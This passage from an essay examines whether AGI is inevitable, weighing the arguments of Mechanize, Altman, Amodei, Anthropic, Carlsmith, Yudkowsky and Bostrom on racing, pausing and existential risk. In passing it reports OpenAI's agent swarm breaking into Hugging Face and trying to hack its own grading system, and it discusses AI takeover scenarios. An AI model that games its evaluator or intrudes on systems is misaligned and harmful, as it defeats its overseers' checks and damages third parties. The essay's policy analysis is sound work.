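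The best reply is that there isn't enough time. Even if Kulveit is right about the trend, it might take a century or more to produce such a civilisation, while AI companies are working on a scale of years. AI might help people coordinate sooner, as Barnett suggested in 2023. He wrote that they could use it to foresee a gradual loss of control and ask it how to prevent one, although he thought they might well fail.

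Only the countries and companies able to build AGI would have to agree to a halt, though it would also require some way of stopping newcomers. Kulveit hasn't shown that this would work. But the second step is a prediction about human behaviour, and he is right that behaviour can change.

### The charge of technocalvinism

Drago, who co-founded a company that builds AI to work on behalf of individual people, also attacks how people use the argument. He calls it "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved or damned. Drago thinks much of the attraction is that nobody is to blame for bringing about a future that is already settled. He adds that believers don't act as if the future were settled. Marx called the revolution a law of history, yet he wrote a pamphlet to start one. Mechanize ended its essay by inviting readers to apply for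 a job and "help accelerate the inevitable".

The complaint about behaviour is weaker than it sounds, because a company can be certain that a technology is coming and still recruit people to make it come sooner. Marx made the same point in *Capital*, where he wrote that a society can't skip the stages of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". As for blame, Barnett and colleagues don't ask anyone to excuse them. They think full automation is good, and they write, "We should be glad". Their belief may be convenient for a company that sells automation, but it could still be true.

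The charge is much stronger against an engineer who suspects that full automation would be a disaster but takes the job because they believe it will happen anyway. Mechanize would have had no reason to advertise the job if the engineer's work made no difference. If that work brings AGI forward by a month, the engineer shares responsibility for whatever happens because of that month.

### What Barnett thought in 2023

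Two years before the Mechanize essay, Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, wrote in an internet forum essay that the chance of long-lasting legal restrictions on advanced AI was between 10 and 50 per cent. Belrose (2023), who also opposed a pause, cites the essay as Barnett's in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*.

Barnett meant restrictions with no fixed end date that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a free market. Governments might ban the technology outright, keep extending a temporary ban, or regulate so strictly that nobody could build it in practice. He thought they would tend to extend a temporary ban because nobody knew how to prove that an AI system was safe.

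Barnett warned that keeping such a pause going for more than a few decades would probably take a global police state, because training advanced AI would become so cheap. The price of computing had halved every two or three years since 1945. Erdil and Besiroglu, later his co-founders at Mechanize, had estimated that in computer vision the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months. Barnett also considered a permanent pause, in which nobody ever built advanced AI, but didn't find it particularly plausible.

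Barnett opposed a long pause in both 2023 and 2025. At first he worried that its supporters might succeed, but later he and his co-authors told them that they would ultimately fail. He had used human cloning and American nuclear power to show how a lasting ban on AI might come about, whereas the 2025 argument treated them as exceptions that revealed little about AI. Barnett has said that his views on AI have changed on various factual and moral questions, though by less than his critics infer.

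He could still hold the old estimate without contradiction, since a ban of 10 or 20 years would only delay AGI. But a reader of *The future of AI is already written* would not guess that one of its authors had recently thought the chance of such a delay might be as high as one in two.

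## The view that careful developers should build AGI because others will

The Mechanize founders want to hasten AGI because they expect it to be good. Some people who think AGI might kill everyone have also decided to build it, and they too assume it is coming. They argue that if somebody is going to build a dangerous machine, it should be somebody careful. OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded partly because of this argument.

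### From Altman's email to Claude's constitution

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers, pay them like start-up employees, and hold the technology for the world through some kind of nonprofit. The two men launched OpenAI with others that December. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company.

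Altman did not tell Musk why he thought stopping was impossible, but he gave his reasons eight years later in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. It argues that the benefits of superintelligence are enormous, that building it gets cheaper every year, that the number of builders is rising fast, and that the technology is "inherently part of the technological path we are on". It adds that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. The remark about the technological path only restates the conclusion, but the other reasons are serious.

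In the same document, though, Altman and his colleagues suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capabilities grow each year. An international inspectorate would check compliance, partly by tracking compute and energy use. Inspectors who could enforce a low yearly limit could probably also detect violations of a complete halt, so the proposal included much of what a halt would need. Altman and his colleagues could reply, as Barnett did, that falling costs would make a lasting ban very hard to enforce, but that objection is much weaker against a ten-year ban.

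Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes this argument in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character it wants its AI model, Claude, to have. *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that the company is in a peculiar position, since it is developing what it believes may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. It calls this "a calculated bet" that, "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. The claim is conditional, and the passage doesn't argue that the condition is true.

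Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping or even substantially slowing AI is "fundamentally untenable". He thinks the formula for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power, and that its creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". If one company doesn't build it, he argued, "others will do so nearly as fast", and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He couldn't see how anyone would persuade those countries to stop, given the technology's value and the lack of any way to enforce a deal. The most he could foresee was a "slight moderation", in which democracies deny their rivals advanced chips and use the resulting lead to build more carefully.

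### What the argument needs

The replaceability argument, in its pure form, is that abstaining changes nothing because someone else would do the same thing. An arms dealer might use it to excuse a sale. A careful AI developer can't use it in that form, because if a rival really would do the *same* thing, the careful company would achieve nothing by entering either. Its founders have to believe that others can replace them in getting AGI built, but not in getting it built safely. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

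1. If the careful company stays out, others will still build AGI, and about as soon.
2. Those others would build it less safely.
3. By entering, the careful company can make the outcome safer, either by getting there first or by influencing its rivals.
4. Its entry does not hasten AGI, or make its rivals more reckless, by enough to cancel that benefit.
5. So it should enter.

Amodei supports the third premise mostly by arguing that a careful developer can influence other companies, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He reports that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

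The argument depends on how likely AGI is to be built if a careful company stays out. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if a careful company leads and 20 per cent if a careless one does. Suppose also that if the careful company enters, AGI is certain to arrive and the careful company is certain to lead. Entering then carries a 10 per cent risk. Staying out carries a risk of 20 per cent multiplied by *p*, the probability that somebody builds AGI anyway. Entering is safer only if 0.20 × *p* is greater than 0.10, so *p* must be above 50 per cent.

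The argument doesn't require AGI to be inevitable, and how likely it has to be depends on how much a careful leader would reduce the risk. If a careful leader would cut the risk from 20 per cent to 2, entering would be safer whenever *p*, the probability that others would build AGI anyway, was above 10 per cent. If it would cut the risk only to 18 per cent, *p* would have to be above 90 per cent. A company that is only slightly safer than its rivals therefore has to be almost sure that they would succeed without it.

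The example favours the careful company by assuming that it will win the race if it enters. If it has only an even chance of winning, entering carries a 15 per cent risk, which is an improvement on staying out only if *p* is above 75 per cent. If the extra competition also makes both companies less careful, and raises their risks from 10 and 20 per cent to 15 and 25, entering carries a 20 per cent risk. That is no better than staying out, even if the careless company is then certain to build AGI.

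Even if others were certain to build AGI, whether a careful company should build it would also depend on timing. If the company's absence gave safety researchers two more years, and their work brought the careless company's risk down to 8 per cent, staying out would be safer even though AGI was coming regardless. Amodei's claim that others would build it "nearly as fast" implies that staying out would delay AGI somewhat, and by September he was writing that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

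These calculations include only the harm from catastrophes. Amodei expects "a hugely better world" if humanity gets through the transition, so he would count never having AGI as a loss and could reasonably enter at a lower *p* than the example allows.

### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic brought AGI closer

OpenAI's early history suggests that its entry mattered, although we can't know how the last decade would have gone without it. In 2015, Altman was worried about Google building AGI. Google had bought DeepMind, a London company already pursuing AGI, and DeepMind apparently took OpenAI seriously. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Altman's warning that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to "try to kill it".

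Pachocki recounts that around 2017, OpenAI became convinced that progress came mainly from computing power. It sought far more computing power than it had planned to use and concentrated on a few lines of research that improved with scale. One of these led to ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, and had a chatbot it had not released to the general public. Within five months of ChatGPT's launch, Google had released a rival and announced that it would merge its two main AI laboratories. Google very likely would not have moved so quickly if OpenAI had never existed.

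However, most of the necessary research was available to anyone. Google had published the transformer, and researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had reported in 2017 that AI models improve predictably as they grow and train on more data. If the method is as simple as Amodei says, somebody would surely have tried it eventually. But Amodei also writes that he and his co-founders were "among the first to document and track" these scaling laws. They published their best-known results in 2020, while at OpenAI, and those results gave other companies a reason to spend heavily on bigger models. In effect, he was predicting that others would soon use a method he had helped to publish.

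OpenAI was already scaling up when Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic, so the company can't have had much effect on whether anyone tried to build AGI. Anthropic's first big decision is the best evidence that if one developer holds back, another will go ahead. By its own account, Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and didn't release it, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, which started a race anyway.

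Anthropic's influence on the pace has grown since then. By September 2026 Karpf thought it was winning the race and "beating OpenAI at its own game". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that although a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices more strongly, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks the bargain is bad because even the best safety practices on offer are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company can start a race to the top without being in front. If that is right, Anthropic could have achieved some of the safety benefit while accelerating the field less.

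OpenAI's founding probably brought AGI forward by more than Anthropic's did, possibly by years. The premise that a new developer doesn't affect when AGI arrives looks false for OpenAI, and doubtful for Anthropic once it took the lead. Founding either company may still have been right if its effect on safety outweighs the lost time, but its founders can't assume that no time was lost.

### Joseph Rotblat

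Joseph Rotblat's decision to leave the original Manhattan Project is relevant to Altman's "Manhattan Project for AI." Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, joined the project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb and thought that only the threat of retaliation could deter Hitler from using it. Late in 1944, at the project's laboratory in Los Alamos, he learned that the Germans had given up trying to build one. He resigned and went back to Britain. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience.

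Rotblat's colleagues tested the first bomb about seven months after he resigned, so his resignation seems to have made no difference to the bomb, as a believer in replaceability could point out. But he had joined because of a rival, Germany, and when Germany dropped out he treated his reason for joining as gone. Most of his colleagues had shared his fear of Germany, yet they stayed after that fear had passed. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1985, he recalled that the reason they gave him most often was scientific curiosity.

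Amodei also names a condition for stopping, which is that Anthropic comes to believe nobody can build AI safely. This differs from Rotblat's condition and doesn't cover what Anthropic would do if its rivals dropped out. Rotblat's condition would be hard to apply to AI anyway, because OpenAI and Anthropic can point to each other, and both can point to China. For either company to have no rivals, several companies and at least two governments would have to stop.

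Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, went further than Rotblat, because he resigned while the rivals were still racing. According to Axios, his colleague Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a plan for making such a system reliably do what people intend. Hubinger's doubt bears on the second and third premises, because a careful company reduces the risk only if its precautions work.

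### The change of autumn 2026

In January Amodei called a substantial slowdown untenable, but by September he was asking for one. Altman had begun to shift in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to protect itself. That month, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed an open letter by AI company employees asking the US government to help make a slowdown possible.

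On 6 September Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. In the same essay he wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he saw this as "the only way to remain at the frontier", though he did not think greatly accelerating research was the right thing for the research community to do collectively. These positions are consistent, because what each company must do to keep up can be bad for all of them together. He also thought the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other people's AI, which again depends on what rivals do.

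*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) gave two reasons for changing course. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which the swarm of OpenAI's agents had also tried to hack the system grading their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

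He still thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter calling for one, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to learn how to control later systems would have been like learning human psychology from "experiments on bacteria". By 2026 the models were showing the kinds of misbehaviour that researchers needed to study.

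This is a good argument when applied to laboratory research. A year's delay in 2023 would have postponed the arrival of the informative models without giving anyone longer to study them, whereas researchers could spend a year's delay in 2026 studying the models they now have. The argument is much weaker when applied to politics, because governments didn't need capable models to start negotiating treaties or working out how to inspect data centres, and both take years. Amodei himself counts more time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down now, and it would also have been a benefit in 2023.

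What he proposed was pacing, which he distinguished from halting training or technical progress. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
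3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei's rivals answered the same day. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow*). He promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right", according to Day (2026), in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*. Neither reply committed anyone to train a model more slowly, but the replies weakened one excuse for racing, because each of the three men now knew that the other two said they wanted to slow down.

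### Which claims of inevitability Amodei still makes

In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable".

He still accepts the first four of the five claims that people make when they call AGI inevitable. He thinks powerful AI is possible, that someone will build it if research continues, and that it is close, although how soon it arrives now depends partly on whether anyone adopts his proposals. He still thinks one company couldn't prevent it by abstaining, since he describes a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI".

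He has given up part of the fifth claim, that no collective effort could prevent, delay or shape AGI. Pacing is a form of delay, and in January he thought only a slight delay was realistic. He has always believed that people could shape AI, and founded a company to do so. He still thinks collective effort can't prevent AGI or achieve a pause of any length.

In his November essay, he gives three reasons for not wanting a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and people can build it safely. He doesn't really defend the claim that a pause is infeasible there. His argument for that claim is from January, when he wrote that nobody could enforce a pause on authoritarian countries.

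Amodei's argument rules out a long pause that China doesn't join, but not a slowdown or a short pause. If the democracies are a year ahead of China, they could slow down until they have used up that year, or stop completely for six months, without China's consent. An open-ended halt would eventually let China overtake them. Whether China could join a long pause depends on whether each side could check that the other was complying, which Amodei described in September as a challenge to take seriously rather than an impossibility.

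## Whether the case for AI existential risk assumes that AGI will be built

Altman and Amodei had to believe that others would build AGI before they could justify building it themselves. Critics often say that warnings about AI depend on the same belief. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction, or of a disaster from which humanity never recovers, and people who say that AGI poses one can sound as if they take its arrival for granted. Whether they really do depends on what they are arguing, because they make three separate arguments:

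1. AGI would be dangerous if somebody built it.
2. The danger is real now, so people should act.
3. People should work on making AGI safe rather than on preventing it.

One can argue that AGI would be dangerous without assuming that anyone will build it. Saying that the danger is real now does require an assumption about whether AGI will be built, but a sizeable probability is enough, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. The advice to work on safety instead of prevention needs the much stronger assumption that trying to prevent AGI would achieve very little.

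A recent debate shows that a call for action needs little certainty. Ege Erdil, a founder of Mechanize, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts, disagreed about how likely AI was to improve so explosively that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at more than 50. According to their host, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they agreed that civilisation needs a workable plan in either case.

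### The chance of arrival and the chance of catastrophe

The three arguments are easier to tell apart with a little arithmetic. Let A be the event that somebody builds AGI within some period, and C a catastrophe that it causes. Then:

Risk = P(A) × P(C | A)

P(A) is the chance that AGI arrives, and P(C | A) is the chance of catastrophe if it does. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has a longer version of the same formula:

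p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, and p₂ is the chance that AI then takes over. The two terms cover a misaligned AI (p₃) and an aligned AI that won't accept correction (p₄). Both terms are multiplied by p₁, so if p₁ is zero, the chance of this kind of doom is also zero.

Restraint mainly lowers the chance of AGI being built, while alignment research lowers the chance that it causes a catastrophe once built. In a hypothetical case, AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being built and, if built, a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A campaign of restraint could cut the chance of it being built to 60 per cent, and a research programme could cut the chance of catastrophe if it is built to 15 per cent.

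| Policy | P(A) | P(C given A) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Restraint | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Alignment research | 80% | 15% | 12% |
| Both | 60% | 15% | 9% |
| Neither, with arrival fixed at 1 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Restraint, with arrival fixed at 1 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Alignment research, with arrival fixed at 1 | 100% | 15% | 15% |

In the first four rows, restraint and research are equally useful, since each removes a quarter of the risk. In the last three, restraint does nothing, because entering 100 per cent in all three rows assumes from the start that it can't help.

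Treating AGI as certain is an easy mistake to make because it barely changes the estimate of the risk. If AGI would carry a 20 per cent existential risk once built, rounding the chance that it is built from 80 per cent up to 100 raises the overall risk from 16 per cent to 20, which is well within the error of any such guess. But the rounding also reduces the estimated value of restraint from a quarter of the risk to nothing, because it leaves no chance that AGI won't be built.

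The choice between making AGI safe and preventing it depends mainly on whether anyone can change the chance that it arrives, which an estimate of that chance doesn't settle. A high estimate may reflect only an expectation that nobody will try to prevent AGI. Someone else might put the chance at 50 per cent because they doubt that AGI is technically possible, yet still consider restraint futile because they believe nobody could stop AGI if it is possible.

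The two probabilities also affect each other, since a delay can also lower the chance of catastrophe, though a badly designed pause could raise it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that such a pause might push the work towards less scrupulous developers or into military programmes. Hardware might also keep improving during a pause, causing AI to advance explosively once it ended.

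### Two estimates of 50 per cent

People who quote the same number for AI risk may be answering different questions, because some may mean the overall risk and others the risk if AGI is built. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the overall risk that everyone dies because of the development of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent. Since this can happen only if such AI is built, his estimate implies that he thinks it is at least about 50 per cent likely to be built, and at least about 50 per cent likely to kill everyone if it is, but not that either is certain. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Irving also writes that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and calls for a pause now.

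Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, also gives a figure of 50 per cent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports it as the chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can, not as a forecast that they will. Christiano's most alarming prediction is also conditional. He sees a one in three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, but only "absent any slowing down", as Patel (2026) puts it in *Paul Christiano*. He wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

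Irving and Christiano both give high numbers without assuming that anything is inevitable. Their figures can look like agreement when placed side by side, but only Irving's allows for the chance that people stop developing AGI.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, who later helped to write Claude's constitution, set out the whole argument for AI risk with a probability at every step. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as research or military strategy, and that make plans and understand what power would do for them. He gave each of these six premises a probability on the assumption that the ones before it are true:

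1. By 2070, building such systems will be possible and affordable (65 per cent).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. Systems that seek power in unintended ways will be much easier to build than ones that don't, and will still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65 per cent).
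5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises multiply to about 5 per cent, though he asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

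None of the premises explicitly states that somebody will build the systems. The premises about feasibility and incentives come closest, and together they have a probability of 52 per cent. A reader who now regards both as settled, and leaves the other four premises' probabilities unchanged, would get an overall probability of about 10 per cent. But a technology can be feasible and attractive to build and still be illegal, so the decision to build has to enter the argument elsewhere.

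It enters at the fourth premise, which is about systems in use causing great damage. Carlsmith doubted that premise partly because people might respond adequately to earlier, smaller accidents. He was pessimistic about this, citing the world's record on climate change, and expected the less responsible developers to go ahead and put pressure on the others. Someone more hopeful can lower his 65 per cent estimate for the premise. If an effective treaty reduced it to 20 per cent, for example, the overall estimate would fall from about 5 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

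Near the end of his report, Carlsmith does assume that powerful AI agents will be built. Discussing whether humanity is ready to create such agents when they might deserve moral concern, he writes that he has assumed that at least some people "are going to barrel ahead anyway", which he calls unfortunate. This is a forecast about what people will do, and elsewhere he makes it conditional, writing that humans will probably be able to create such agents "absent catastrophe, deliberate choice, or other disruption of scientific progress". His argument that these agents would be dangerous would be just as strong if everyone chose not to build them.

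### Yudkowsky in 2008 and 2025

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a particularly good test of whether the case for existential risk assumes that AGI will be built, because he has drawn opposite recommendations from much the same argument about danger. In his 2008 book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he argued that people wrongly expect an AI to think and want as humans do. In his view, an AI could have almost any goal, and one vastly more intelligent than humans could kill everyone without hating anyone, because it had another use for their atoms. These claims about such an AI would be true whether or not anyone ever built one.

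The assumption that AGI will arrive entered his argument when he considered what people should do. He sorted strategies by how many people would have to cooperate. He thought a small group with enough talent and money could speed up a desirable technology, but slowing a dangerous one would take a majority of voters or countries, which is difficult. Giving up a technology altogether would usually require everyone to cooperate, which he considered impossible. So he recommended working out how to build an AI with good goals.

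*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, makes the opposite recommendation. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI until it performs well, rather than designing it piece by piece, and can't see what goals this has given it. Humans evolved a taste for sugar because it provided energy, then invented sweeteners that provide none. In the same way, they think, an AI trained to be helpful would end up with goals that nobody intended. They argue that a superintelligence with such goals would take the resources people need to live, and that nobody would get a second attempt because it would win any conflict.

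*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, however careful the builder, and concludes that nobody should build it. By Bostrom's account, Yudkowsky and Soares want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They think catastrophe is almost certain if superintelligence arrives, so the overall risk is nearly the same as the chance that it arrives. In their view, alignment research can't reduce the risk much in the time available, so the only way to reduce it is to not build superintelligence.

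Yudkowsky and Soares argue for their high probability of catastrophe, and they limit it to current methods. If they simply assumed a probability of 1, they would make the opposite mistake to the one in the table, because alignment research would then be worthless by assumption. Bostrom notes that they even seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay in which genetically engineered geniuses would help humanity prepare. But the case for a ban is much easier to make at their probability of catastrophe than at Carlsmith's.

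The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and Soares runs, also separates the danger of superintelligence from when it might arrive. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts human extinction "if researchers build superintelligent AI" with anything like today's understanding. It separately forecasts that AI more capable than any human could arrive within a year or two, and says a wait of two decades would be moderately surprising. It then argues that an aggressive enough policy could avert the catastrophe. The forecast adds urgency, but the argument about extinction doesn't depend on it.

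### The charge of hidden determinism

Some scholars think that writers on AI risk are determinists. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) write that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark "argue that AGI is an unavoidable milestone", citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Tegmark's *Life 3.0* but quoting neither. They add that this argument shifts attention from present harms to speculative ones.

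Neither Bostrom's *Superintelligence* nor Tegmark's *Life 3.0* says that AGI will inevitably be built. *Superintelligence* is about what could follow if people some day build machines more intelligent than themselves. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, also states his thesis conditionally, saying that true AI, "if it is realized", might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Tegmark describes a dozen possible futures, including some in which superintelligence never arrives. In one of these, a surveillance state permanently bans the research, and in another, people go back to living without modern technology. Oldenburg and Papyshev also count MIRI among those who present AI's course as predetermined, although they report that MIRI wants an international effort to halt or strictly regulate development.

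Fisher and Severini acknowledge that Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied instead on surveys of experts, from which he concluded that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by the middle of the century. They suspect that the experts had themselves absorbed the idea that history is heading for a Singularity, and that the surveys therefore made an old belief look scientific. The sample gives this suspicion some support. Only 31 per cent of the people approached for the later survey replied, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's organisers had run.

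If the survey's critics are right, Bostrom overestimated the chance that AGI would arrive by mid-century. The danger would then be less urgent, but AGI would be no safer. Events have so far supported the experts more than their critics, since by September 2026 there was a serious case that AGI already existed. A bigger problem is that respondents were asked to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption, so their answers couldn't show how likely anyone was to stop that work. A reader who treats the dates as an unconditional forecast has therefore assumed, without noticing, that AGI will be built.

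Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is better evidence for the charge. According to the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, it holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that the laws of physics allow if scientific and technological development continues. Superintelligence would presumably be one of these capabilities.

How deterministic the conjecture is depends on which research would have to stop for it not to apply. If that is only AI research, the conjecture amounts to little more than the claim that people who keep trying will eventually succeed, and it would not apply under a ban on AI. The conjecture is much stronger if research in general would have to stop, because it then implies that nobody can permanently give up one important technology while continuing with the rest. Bostrom seems to have meant the stronger version. In *The Future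 of Humanity* (2009), he accepted that the conjecture would be false if research continued but some feasible technology was never developed. A lasting ban on AI alone would be such a case.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the conjecture to argue that people should try to change the order in which technologies arrive, by delaying dangerous ones and hastening those that protect against them. The book also gives far more space to controlling a superintelligence than to never building one. The charge of determinism fails against his argument that superintelligence would be dangerous, but it has some force against his advice, which depended on a view about whether people can refuse a technology permanently.

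### Scenarios in which nobody resists

Other writers expect no sudden takeover. In a scenario by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, companies replace workers with AI, machines produce more and more of the culture, and governments come to rely on AI for their decisions, until institutions no longer serve people. Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, that accumulate until society collapses.

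In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, says he thinks such scenarios are still technologically deterministic. He credits them with including the economy, culture and politics, but objects that these play little active part. All the feedback in the scenarios makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", although in real history people organise, resist and change their minds. He expects people to react to what they think AI will do as well as to what it has done, much as depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing that it is about to fail. He calls the upheaval that this could cause a "social singularity", and thinks it might come before any technological one.

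The best reply is that Kulveit's scenario predicts and explains the lack of effective opposition. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need citizens' labour and taxes, and a strike achieves little when machines do the work. The scenario also shows where current trends lead if nobody intervenes, as warnings normally do. Kulveit clearly thinks intervention is possible, since he criticised the Mechanize founders for ignoring the chance that humanity will learn to coordinate.

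That answers Jedlička only for the later stages. Early on, people still have jobs, votes and the power to strike, and anyone defending the scenario has to explain why people wouldn't use this leverage in time. The autumn 2026 calls for slower progress came at such an early stage, which is some evidence for his view. But he doesn't claim that resistance would make AI safe. He thinks the future could go several ways, and serious social conflict during the development of AGI could easily make developers less careful.

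### Bostrom's fear of a permanent ban

By 2026 Bostrom worried that people might permanently prevent superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone now alive will otherwise die. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would have about 1,400 if it kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so *x* must be below about 97 per cent.

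In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent. The 97 per cent figure leaves out everyone who might be born later and compares launching now only with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety improves, his models often recommend a delay, usually of less than ten years. In an online discussion, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom said that he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people as his considered view.

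For the question of inevitability, the interesting part is that never launching is one of the options. Bostrom fears that a pause meant to be brief could become one that "calcifies into a de facto permaban". He thinks the danger depends on who does the pausing:

- A company that uses up its lead over its rivals can pause only until they catch up, so the pause ends by itself.
- A government moratorium could last longer than it should, especially if it came from a mass movement that made the very idea of superintelligence shameful.
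- A tightly enforced international ban carries the greatest risk of permanence, because development could not continue anywhere else.

Bostrom also describes how a ban might last without anyone deciding to make it permanent. Whoever was in charge of superintelligence might postpone the launch each time the date arrived, like a swimmer who keeps putting off a plunge into cold water. He thinks competition would probably prevent this if there were several developers. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide discretion over the date.

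This is very different from the claim that no collective effort could stop AGI. It also describes the kind of case that would refute the strong version of his conjecture. He also lists the opposite danger, that a pause would fail because work continued in secret or in countries that refused to join. The same pause can't fail in both ways, but it is consistent to fear both, since a weak pause might let work continue and a strict one might never end.

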